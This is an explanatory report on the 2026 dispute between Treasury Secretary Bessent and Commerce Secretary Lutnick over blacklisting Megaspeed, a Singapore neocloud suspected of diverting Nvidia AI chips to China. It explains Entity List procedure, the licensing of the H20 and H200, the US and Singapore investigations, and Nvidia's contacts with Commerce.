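# The Bessent–Lutnick dispute over Nvidia chip sales to Megaspeed

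## What the dispute is about, and how the United States controls chip exports

On 13 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, blamed the Commerce Department, led by Howard Lutnick, for not blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of passing restricted Nvidia chips to China. Lotz (2026) reported in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* that Bessent told CNBC the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the Office of the US Trade Representative had for months favoured blacklisting the company, but that Commerce "has the pen". Megaspeed was blacklisted ten days later, on 23 November. The dispute is about who could have acted in the months before then, who held back, and why.

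Bessent and Lutnick both joined President Donald Trump's cabinet from the finance industry in early 2025. Under Lutnick, Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR determine which goods, software and technology need US government permission for export.

Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid revelations of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and has since returned to the post. *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony* (Cameron, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some US intelligence officials suspect Alice Huang acted as an asset of China's Ministry of State Security, which Beijing denies.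 Jensen Huang told a Senate panel that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

Megaspeed sells computing power from data centres. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that the company began in 2015 as 7Road International, took its present name in 2023 and grew into the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The Justice and Commerce departments confirmed in a joint statement on 17 November that the company was under investigation (Department of Justice, 2026). No criminal charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia were publicly known in early December. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the press reports about its business.

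### Why the chips matter, and how BIS measures them

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, under President Joe Biden. Becher explains in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* that the purpose was to keep the Chinese military and surveillance agencies from getting the best processing power. The rules cut China off from Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and a revision in October 2023 extended them to more processors.

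By 2026, official concern had narrowed to the training of advanced AI models. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in the week after Bessent's remark, is meant to make it harder for companies from China and other countries of concern to train such models on US chips. It exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, which BIS considers a lesser threat.

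Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended selling chips to China on CNBC in 2025. He argued that Chinese firms could build their own, and that the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build" so that they keep buying American ones. On this view, selling second-rate chips protects the US lead by taking customers from Huawei, the main Chinese maker. Critics such as Representative John Moolenaar reply that even those chips could strengthen China's military. Much therefore depends on which chips count as second-rate.

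BIS draws that line largely with a score called total processing performance. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on (how many binary digits each number occupies). A typical AI chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference, so a manufacturer cannot lower the score by quoting the chip's speed in a different number format.

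Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip of 2022 and 2023, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under the export limits for China, performs about 148 trillion. The scores are then:

- H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip many of the zeros in its data, but this calculation does not use them. The October 2023 rules covered any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. The H100 scored more than three times that threshold and the H20 about half of it. A further test, based on performance per square millimetre, covered some chips with lower scores, but not the H20.

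By this measure, an H100 equals nearly seven H20s. But the measure ignores memory, which is a strength of the H20. According to Becher, the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and transfers data at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the standard H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a finished model can answer users' requests, whereas training a new model depends more on raw computing power. The H20 is therefore much better for running AI than its score suggests.

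The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same score, but its larger and faster memory makes it perform better in practice. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that came after both.

### Licensing: may this chip go to this buyer?

US officials have two separate powers over such sales. They can grant or deny a license to sell a particular chip to a particular buyer. They can also add the buyer to a blacklist called the Entity List, after which American suppliers need permission to sell it almost anything.

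An exporter must apply to BIS for a licence, which permits a sale but does not show that one took place. The chance of approval depends on BIS's review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Case-by-case review gives the applicant a real chance. BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review for China in January 2026, according to its *News and Updates*, on conditions that include testing in the United States by an independent laboratory.

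*Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), an executive order from President Bill Clinton, lets the State, Defense and Energy departments review any licence application that Commerce receives. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, with reasons, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the application goes to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, considers the recommendations and decides alone. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal, ultimately to the president. The process must end or reach the president within 90 days, not counting certain pauses, such as those for checks on the buyer. Treasury has no standing right to review licences, though Commerce may consult it.

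This process applies only if a sale needs a licence, and sales to Singapore mostly did not. BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before then, a company with its headquarters or parent in China needed a licence wherever it took delivery, but a genuinely Singaporean company could ordinarily buy Nvidia's best chips without US approval. The argument over Megaspeed therefore became an argument over listing, because a listing would have created a licence requirement for a Singapore buyer where the ordinary rules had none.

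### Listing: how a company gets onto the blacklist

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

The standard of evidence is much lower than in a criminal court. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities*, a section of Part 744 of the EAR, requires officials to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has been involved in such activities, is involved in them, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Its examples include obstructing an end-use check, which is an inspection to see whether exported goods are where they should be, and conduct that raises a risk of export violations.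 So the government does not have to prove that a company diverted any chips, and the section does not require it to wait for a criminal investigation to finish.

The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out its procedure, which matters because much of the later dispute is about who could have done what.

Any agency on the committee may propose an addition. It sends the proposal to the chair, who comes from Commerce, and the chair circulates it to the other members.

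The voting members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", Treasury. They vote within 30 days after the chair first circulates a proposal, unless they all agree to postpone. Adding a name to the list takes a simple majority, while removing a name or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote.

An agency that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, a body of assistant secretaries. From there it can appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the department heads, and then to the president. If a vote at any level produces no majority by the deadline, the matter automatically goes to the next level.

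Once the decision is final, the chair passes it to BIS, which drafts the amendment to the list. The decision counts as clearance from all the member agencies, including those that voted against it, so the text does not go through further interagency review. BIS also does not have to invite public comment before publishing the amendment.

The Clinton order sets the membership and deadlines for the appeal stages. A losing agency has 5 days to appeal to the advisory committee, which has 11 days to decide. There are then 5 days to appeal to the board, 11 for the board to decide, and 5 to appeal to the president. Including the 30 days for the original vote, the longest route from circulation to the president takes about 67 days. Commerce chairs both appeal bodies, and the Commerce Secretary personally chairs the board. The voting members of both are now Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The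 order also gave a seat to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which has since merged into the State Department. Treasury is a member of neither body, although both may invite outsiders to take part.

Under these rules, the agencies Bessent listed on television may not have had enough votes to add Megaspeed over Commerce's objection. The Trade Representative has no seat on the End-User Review Committee, while State and Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) always have one. If Treasury also had a seat in this case, the three departments held a majority of the five votes and could have added Megaspeed. Without Treasury, State and Defense held only two of four votes. They would have needed Energy, whose position Bessent did not mention, for a majority. A tie would have sent the question to a higher level.

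Some press accounts went further than Bessent had. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* that the decision ultimately lay with Lutnick, and Mollman (2026) wrote in *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* that Commerce had the final say. Under the regulation, however, Commerce has one vote and no veto over additions, and the president has the final say.

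Commerce's main advantage is its control over timing. The 30-day clock starts only when the chair circulates a proposal, and Supplement No. 5 sets no deadline for circulating it or for BIS to draft and publish the amendment. Commerce could therefore delay a listing at both stages. Bessent's remark leaves unclear whether any agency formally proposed listing Megaspeed. If one did and the chair delayed circulating the proposal, the charge against Commerce is serious. If the other agencies only argued for a listing in meetings, they did not use a procedure that could have put the question to the president in a little over two months.

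BIS can also notify an exporter individually, in an "is informed" letter, that sales to a named customer now need a licence. It can do this on the same evidence that would justify a listing, without amending the public list. The letter binds only the companies that receive it. BIS could therefore have required a licence for Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed while the committee was still arguing.

Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, counted one round of additions to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. BIS made none between October 2025 and 26 June 2026, after Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached a trade truce at Busan in South Korea and Commerce paused export control actions affecting China. Many other possible targets also stayed off the list in those months, which makes it harder to read Megaspeed's omission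 as a favour to one company.

### What a listing does to a company

Suppliers need a licence to export, re-export or transfer to a company on the Entity List any goods its entry covers, and they lose almost all of the exceptions that would otherwise let them ship without one. Megaspeed's entry covers everything subject to the EAR, and licence applications face a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Suppliers therefore need a licence to send Megaspeed AI chips and even a cable or replacement fan of American origin.

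This falls short of a ban, since a supplier can always apply for a licence, but in practice many do not. BIS advises US companies to treat any transaction with a listed organisation as a red flag, and the penalties for violations are heavy. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping machines worth $126 million to a listed Chinese company through South Korea without a licence. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods.

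US export controls can apply to foreign suppliers because the foreign direct product rule covers certain goods made abroad with US technology. Under that rule, the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to a $36 million penalty for sending sensors and software to Huawei and its listed affiliates. The rule matters for Nvidia, which has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

The licence requirement that comes with a listing applies to the movement of goods, so a listed firm can keep and use the chips it already owns. As far as the listing is concerned, it can also go on selling computing time on them to customers elsewhere. A listing does not freeze a company's bank accounts or convict it of anything. It affects an existing data centre more slowly, as spare parts and upgrades become hard to get. Goods in transit may also be exempt. When BIS listed 24 organisations on an earlier occasion, it let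 shipments already on their way to port continue under the old terms, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. The date of a listing therefore matters a great deal in a case like Megaspeed's, because the company can keep any chips delivered before then.

A listing also does not automatically cover related companies. BIS tried to change this in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which would have applied the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. Koren and Spicher estimate that the rule would have added about 20,000 companies in China alone. The trade truce led to the rule's suspension within weeks, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs that suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then BIS has to name each company separately, as it did in November 2026 when it listed Megaspeed with its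 parent and subsidiaries. A network can set up a new company, or rename an old one, and operate under an unlisted name until the committee votes again.

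## 2024 and 2025: Megaspeed's chip purchases and the Commerce investigation

Megaspeed, formerly 7Road International, started as an offshoot of the Chinese video game company 7Road, according to the ChinaTechNews.com article *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Its sole owner is Swiftdata, a Singapore company that dates from October 2023, according to a Reuters account of the company's filings, carried in The Business Times' *Jensen Huang’s alleged links to Chinese spy* (2026). The filings name the same two Singapore citizens as the only officers of both companies.

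After changing its name in March 2023, Megaspeed became a neocloud, the industry's term for a company that buys servers full of AI chips, installs them in data centres and rents out computing time. Customers can then train or run AI models without owning the hardware. Nvidia gave the company its approval within four days of its creation, according to a Bloomberg article that Free Malaysia Today published as *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Bloomberg dates that creation to 2023 and names Alice Huang as the founder, so it presumably means the relaunch under the new name.

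The filings don't reliably show who ran the company. According to press accounts cited by Reuters, Alice Huang (Chinese name Huang Le) left the post of managing director in November 2023 after eight months. But the US government described her as chief executive in June 2025. Singapore's government called her chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers". Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025.

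Megaspeed's ownership matters legally because Singapore's exemption from the licence requirement did not cover companies with a Chinese parent. US investigators have looked into the company's ownership as well as possible smuggling. If it had a Chinese parent, its purchases could have broken the rules even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. The rule depends on where the company and its parent are headquartered, so chief executive Huang's residence in Hong Kong would not settle the question.

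### What Megaspeed bought

According to press reports, Megaspeed's assets grew roughly ninetyfold, from $33 million in 2023 to about $3 billion in 2024. The increase shows how quickly the company gained the means to buy hardware on a large scale. It doesn't measure profit, because assets include borrowed money, customers' deposits, and the servers bought with that money.

Megaspeed did much of its buying through Speedmatrix, its Malaysian subsidiary, which reportedly bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment. Of the large figures reported, this is the closest to a measure of the hardware the group acquired.

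Reuters reported a higher figure, $13.3 billion, after reviewing internal Megaspeed documents. The documents cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's version of the story, *Megaspeed records uncover US$13bil in Nvidia deals involving Chinese firms* (2026). Reuters described the total as contracts for Nvidia hardware that falls under US export controls on China. But the total also includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to the summary in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

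The $13.3 billion therefore measures approved business and is probably well above the value of the chips. An approved order may never be delivered. The same money can also be counted twice, once when a customer pays a deposit and again when Megaspeed spends it on servers. The records also include about $300 million in cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, which would not have brought the group new hardware or outside income.

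One customer, Apex Enterprise Solutions, deposited $3.6 billion, more than a quarter of the total, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, which draws on the same records. Apex is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The refundable deposits accompanied agreements for systems based on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and for computing capacity through 2028. The records also list an $804 million order for Blackwell-generation GB300 systems from a supplier with links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker.

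These documents suggest that such a small company may have been able to afford so much equipment because its largest customer put up a good part of the money. They do not by themselves show that any chip went to China.

The South Korean broadcaster YTN, citing Reuters and The Information, reported that chips worth $7.5 billion or more reached Chinese companies through a network linked to Alice Huang. The claim appears in a short EconoTimes item, two steps removed from the original reporting. The network may be wider than Megaspeed, and "reached" could mean that the companies received the chips or only that they could use them.

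### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The suspected smuggling route ran through Malaysia. Singapore's fullest account of it is the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement dated 12 November. Companies under investigation bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without the servers ever entering the Singapore market. Police then investigated whether the servers had gone from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. The ministry did not name that destination, but US officials suspect it was China.

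Such a route is hard to police because no single government has all the records. Singapore has the declarations that companies made there, Malaysia has customs records of what arrived and left, and the original supplier, often in the United States, knows what it sold and to whom. The ministry said the Singapore police could not rely on the declarations alone and needed records from the places where the servers started and ended up.

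Nvidia may also not deal directly with the buyer. Server makers build Nvidia's chips into their own machines and sell many of these in South-East Asia, so Nvidia can lose track of a chip well before a smuggler gets it.

On 13 November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that it was working with customs to establish whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix had re-exported any of the chips it brought into the country, as AsiaOne reported in *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). US officials had inspected Megaspeed nearly seventeen months earlier.

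In 2024 and 2025, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad by remote access. The servers stayed in Malaysia, and the customer's engineers sent their data and programs over the internet. A Chinese company could therefore, without anyone breaking the export rules, train a model on chips that it could not have imported. Megaspeed's business gave it a lawful reason to have Chinese customers, so large payments from them are weak evidence of smuggling.

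How the export rules applied to the Alibaba contracts depends on who received and controlled the Blackwell systems. If Megaspeed owned them and rented them to Apex, the arrangement was remote access. If Apex took delivery itself, it would have needed a licence even in Singapore, because its parent is Chinese. The total value of the contracts does not show which of these happened.

Two press reports point more directly to physical diversion. Bloomberg reported on 28 November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang. If that is right, restricted chips did get into China, but linking them to Megaspeed still depends on tracing them to servers that Megaspeed or Speedmatrix had bought.

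The other report concerned a shortfall of about 50,000 chips. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, writes that the gap was in the inventory data Nvidia gave the US government. The article also mentions reports that further imports followed the June 2025 inspection. A gap that large would be difficult to explain by minor misplacement, but chips can also be missing from an inventory because they are in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody counted. Neither government has published its own count.

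### Two investigations that met in June 2025

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, before Trump and Lutnick took office. In a joint statement in November 2026, partly a response to press reports that the case had stalled, the Justice and Commerce Departments said the investigation began because monitoring for chip diversion had detected suspicious activity. They did not describe the activity or say which month the investigation began.

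In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service opened a separate investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed, and their key officers, on suspicion of false declarations over the purchase of servers. No foreign government had asked for the investigation, and Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The case depends on whether someone lied in Singapore, which may be easier to prove than a breach of US rules but doesn't address much of what the US government wants to know.

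In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales are important because many chips reach their users inside another company's servers.

The following month, according to the joint statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave a later date when congressional staff questioned him in late 2026. According to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, he testified that in October 2025 he directed Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix.

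The two dates might mark two steps, such as an internal flag in June and a full block in October. If sales stopped only in October, Megaspeed could have kept buying for four more months after Commerce began asking questions. That would fit the reports of imports after the June inspection, though those shipments could also have come from earlier orders or other suppliers' stock.

Teter told the committee that Nvidia had blocked sales to businesses in Alice Huang's wider network since November, but that it might not have told the server makers that distribute its products in South-East Asia. The committee's summary does not specify whether those server makers had known about the earlier block on Megaspeed.

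The US and Singaporean governments give different accounts of their officials' visit to Megaspeed on 24 June 2025. According to the US departments, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials jointly carried out an on-site end-use check and interviewed Huang, which the departments call an "enforcement action". Singapore says BIS carried out a voluntary post-shipment verification, a check after delivery that the company agrees to, and that Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day for their own case. The ministry added that it had not known of any US interest in Megaspeed or Huang before this.

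Two friendly governments had therefore been investigating the same company for about four months, and one did not know about the other's investigation. The check may also have been limited in scope. The servers that interested the Singapore police had gone on to Malaysia, so inspectors could not have counted them at premises in Singapore. Neither government has disclosed what the inspectors looked at or found.

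The police impounded Huang's passport that day to keep her available, since she did not live in Singapore. They returned it eight months later.

### August 2025: Nvidia's lawyer approaches the investigators

The most contested episode occurred while the police still held that passport. The New York Times reported in November 2026, citing an unnamed Commerce official, that Teter had emailed BIS officials in August 2025 about the Megaspeed case. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* summarises that account, in which Teter wrote that Under Secretary Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact the officials. The staff declined to meet him and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

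Teter has since confirmed part of this, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's account of his testimony. He learned by email in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives, Jay Puri and Raymond Teh, had met with Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer. They had discussed Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on" with Megaspeed.

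Teter spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, "probably" within days. Shortly afterwards he told Kessler about what he called a "strange issue", and Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials in charge. When he asked them about the investigation, they reportedly answered that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual".

In both accounts, Kessler was involved before the emails went out and the investigators refused, but what Kessler meant is open to dispute. Senior officials ordinarily direct company lawyers to the right office, and Nvidia had reason to talk to Commerce, which had asked for its sales records three months earlier. Teter reportedly claimed in the emails that he had permission to contact the investigators. Permission suggests more approval than a referral does, so the exact wording matters. A lawyer who wanted an answer would have had reason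 to make the referral sound like an endorsement.

Teter's question is more troubling than the call itself. He was asking about the state of an investigation into a customer, days after speaking to the customer's lawyer and to the executive at the centre of the case. If the investigators had answered, he could have passed on what they told him. Nothing in the committee's summary suggests that he learned anything or intended to tell Megaspeed. But when Teter was asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, he replied that one "must consider the possibility".

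Commerce repeated Kessler's phrase in its answer to the Times, saying it had acted "strictly by the book" and had been "aggressively enforcing its rules". The evidence on the emails mostly supports the department, since its staff gave nothing away and its under secretary reportedly backed them the same day.

### The handover to the Justice Department

The Times reported that Commerce's investigation was well under way when it stopped suddenly in late 2025. Its unnamed sources said this was because the Justice Department, which was running a criminal inquiry into Megaspeed, had asked Commerce to pause. Slashdot (2026) quoted the Times report under the headline *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*, which suggests a link between the halt and Teter's emails.

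Commerce and Justice say that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June check, as part of a normal sequence. They gave no date for the change and mentioned neither Teter nor a pause. According to 吳, the claims that the departments meant to rebut included the claim that the investigation had stopped and a suggestion in some reports that officials had paused it to avoid tainting the case.

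The accounts can be reconciled if Commerce stopped its own work while prosecutors continued the government's investigation. No published evidence shows that Teter's emails caused the handover, and the order of events proves little because a criminal inquiry would be enough to explain it. If the emails were the cause, either someone persuaded prosecutors to take on a case that Nvidia preferred to see dropped, or Justice stepped in because it no longer trusted Commerce with the case. The second possibility at least makes sense, but nobody has produced evidence for it. Whether the criminal case also explains the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is a separate question.

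Commerce opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, but few people outside the government seem to have known about it. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked for a Commerce inquiry into claims that Megaspeed had diverted chips, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

The criminal investigation was still open in December 2026. By then the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). A witness subpoena requires a company to supply evidence and is not an accusation against it.

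### Singapore asks for help

While the American case moved between departments, Singapore's police sought records from Supermicro, an American server supplier, but found its cooperation limited. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that at a meeting on 7 July 2025, less than two weeks after the check at Megaspeed, police and prosecutors asked US authorities to help secure Supermicro's cooperation. Some accounts date this request to September 2025. Since September, police and prosecutors have repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI.

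The ministry said that as of November 2026, Singapore had still received only "limited information or assistance" about Supermicro. It did not accuse Supermicro of an offence or say that Washington had refused all help with Megaspeed. Its complaint was chiefly about the Justice Department and the FBI, which Singapore says it asked repeatedly, rather than about how Lutnick's Commerce Department handled the blacklist.

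In February 2026 the police, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed any offence connected with the declarations. The ministry did not claim that the missing American records would have changed this. It found that she had knowingly given the police inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. She received a stern warning and a ban on returning, and left on 26 February, the day she got her passport back.

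The investigation of Megaspeed and six people continues, although none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four individuals and four companies in similar cases, with offences that include fraud over server purchases and carry prison terms of up to 20 years. On 24 November 2026, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (The Star, 2026) reported that Singapore and the United States were working on a mechanism to help enforce the American controls.

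### The suspicions about Alice Huang

Some US officials suspect that Alice Huang worked with Chinese intelligence. The New York Times reported that she was in contact with China's main spy agency for more than a year during her relationship with Jensen Huang. Two people familiar with the matter were more cautious. They told Reuters that the agencies were still trying to establish her relationship with the Ministry of State Security, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Judging by the evidence so far, they thought it likelier that she had passed on information as an "asset" than that she had trained as a professional spy.

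Headlines that call Huang a spy obscure that difference. An asset may be anyone from a paid informant to a business executive who answers an official's questions, and executives with interests in China may find such questions hard to avoid. Beijing has rejected the espionage allegations, and Reuters could not verify them or reach Huang for comment. Singapore had access to her for eight months but did not investigate her for espionage.

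The espionage suspicion is also separate from the chip case, because Huang could have passed on information about Nvidia even if no servers left Malaysia. Megaspeed could also have diverted thousands of chips without a spy agency's help. BIS did not need to settle the espionage question before listing the company, because a significant risk of diversion was sufficient grounds.

In May 2026, after leaving Megaspeed, Huang approached a group of Nvidia employees during Jensen Huang's visit to Beijing and asked for a job in government affairs in China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. She had left Singapore three months earlier. She did not get the job. Bloomberg has since reported that she is in China with the government's knowledge.

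Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful" and says it complies with US and local laws on shipments of advanced technology. Nvidia responded to the Reuters records by saying that its "policy is to comply". Teter's testimony gives some idea of how Nvidia applied that policy. He indicated that in 2025 he might not have regarded a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. For a customer with tens of thousands of chips, 50 missing chips could be a bookkeeping error, but 50 is also enough to fill several powerful AI servers.

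## April 2025 to November 2026: Commerce's decisions on chips for China

While Commerce was investigating Megaspeed, it was deciding which Nvidia chips Chinese companies could buy openly. The same officials handled both matters. The buyers they approved included Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary, Apex, had paid Megaspeed billions of dollars in deposits.

### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a 15% share

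In April 2025 the administration barred Nvidia from shipping the H20 to China. The ban went further than the limits BIS set in October 2023, which the chip met. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had lifted the restriction. In a letter to Lutnick dated 3 December 2025, Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote that the reversal followed lobbying by Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

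In August the administration made the reversal conditional, allowing Nvidia and its rival AMD to sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds. At the end of the month Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that the government had published no regulation to put the requirement into effect (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had sold no H20s to customers in China that quarter. It thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues eased, but left those sales out of its forecast.

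The 15% share was therefore a bargain with two companies, and in its first weeks it applied to no sales at all.

### The October 2025 truce and the blacklist

At the end of October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan. China promised to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Fortune (2025), and to suspend for a year the stricter controls it had announced that month. The United States extended a pause on some of its tariffs.

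The United States also agreed to suspend the affiliates rule, an export control that extends the blacklist to listed companies' subsidiaries. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), said the suspension would last one year from 10 November. The rule had taken effect only on 29 September, according to DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025). China's new mineral controls dated from 9 October, ten days later. In effect, the two governments agreed to suspend these measures in exchange for each other.

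The reach of the Entity List had therefore become part of a trade bargain. What the two sides understood about adding individual companies is less well documented. At a House hearing on 14 July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Commerce had added no Chinese company to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) covers the hearing.

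This claim can be checked because BIS must publish every addition in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Koren and Spicher's count, which runs to 26 June 2026, supports Meeks and shows a gap that was not limited to Chinese companies. Their count and Meeks's statement together cover about nine months. The common description of a gap of more than a year is accurate only if BIS also published no additions between mid-July and 23 November, when it listed Megaspeed, and neither source covers those four months. BIS published a major rule on chip licences in January 2026, so a general standstill in its rule-making cannot explain the gap.

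Reuters reported a likelier explanation in June 2026. According to AsiaOne's summary, two people familiar with the matter said Commerce had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as national security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The companies included DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, and the memory chip maker ChangXin. The sources are anonymous, but their account is consistent with the gap in listings, since an agency that normally adds names every five weeks is unlikely to stop for nine months by accident. Kessler did not dispute the gap at the hearing, answering that it was important to enforce the list as it stood. By then, other departments in the administration were pressing for Megaspeed to be added.

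The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. BIS filed a two-month extension on the afternoon of 5 November and published it on 9 November. The notice gives no policy reason. American and Chinese officials held a trade call on 6 November, and China announced two-month extensions of its own on 9 November. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that these covered additional tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American organisations and measures against another 11 companies. Since BIS filed its notice before the call, Washington had probably already decided on the extension. The two governments were still exchanging concessions only days before Bessent criticised Commerce on television.

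### December 2025: the H200 for 25%

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the sales. AMD's MI325X, a comparable chip, got the same terms, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

Hours earlier, the Justice Department had announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. It called such chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and "integral to modern military applications". A licence lets the government choose the buyer and attach conditions, which smuggling prevents, so the two announcements do not strictly contradict each other. But the government now had to explain why it would license the sale of chips that its own prosecutors considered so dangerous in Chinese hands.

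Trump seems to have set the terms himself. According to Cameron, Jensen Huang told lawmakers a year later that Trump "started at 50 percent", that he himself had suggested 15%, and that he accepted 25% when Trump decided on it. If so, Lutnick's department was carrying out Trump's decision when it changed the rules for the H200. It had more discretion over which buyers then received licences.

Nvidia had also lobbied hard. Tim Teter, the general counsel who had asked Commerce about the Megaspeed investigation in August 2025, led the campaign, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). Its unnamed sources said he spoke several times a day with officials, including Lutnick. Such lobbying is legal, but it meant Nvidia had a close working relationship with the department that was investigating one of its largest customers in South-East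 Asia.

Trump said allowing the sales would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Kessler said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is a more formal version of Lutnick's argument that Chinese companies should stay dependent on American chips. Developers who write software for Nvidia's hardware have a reason to keep buying it.

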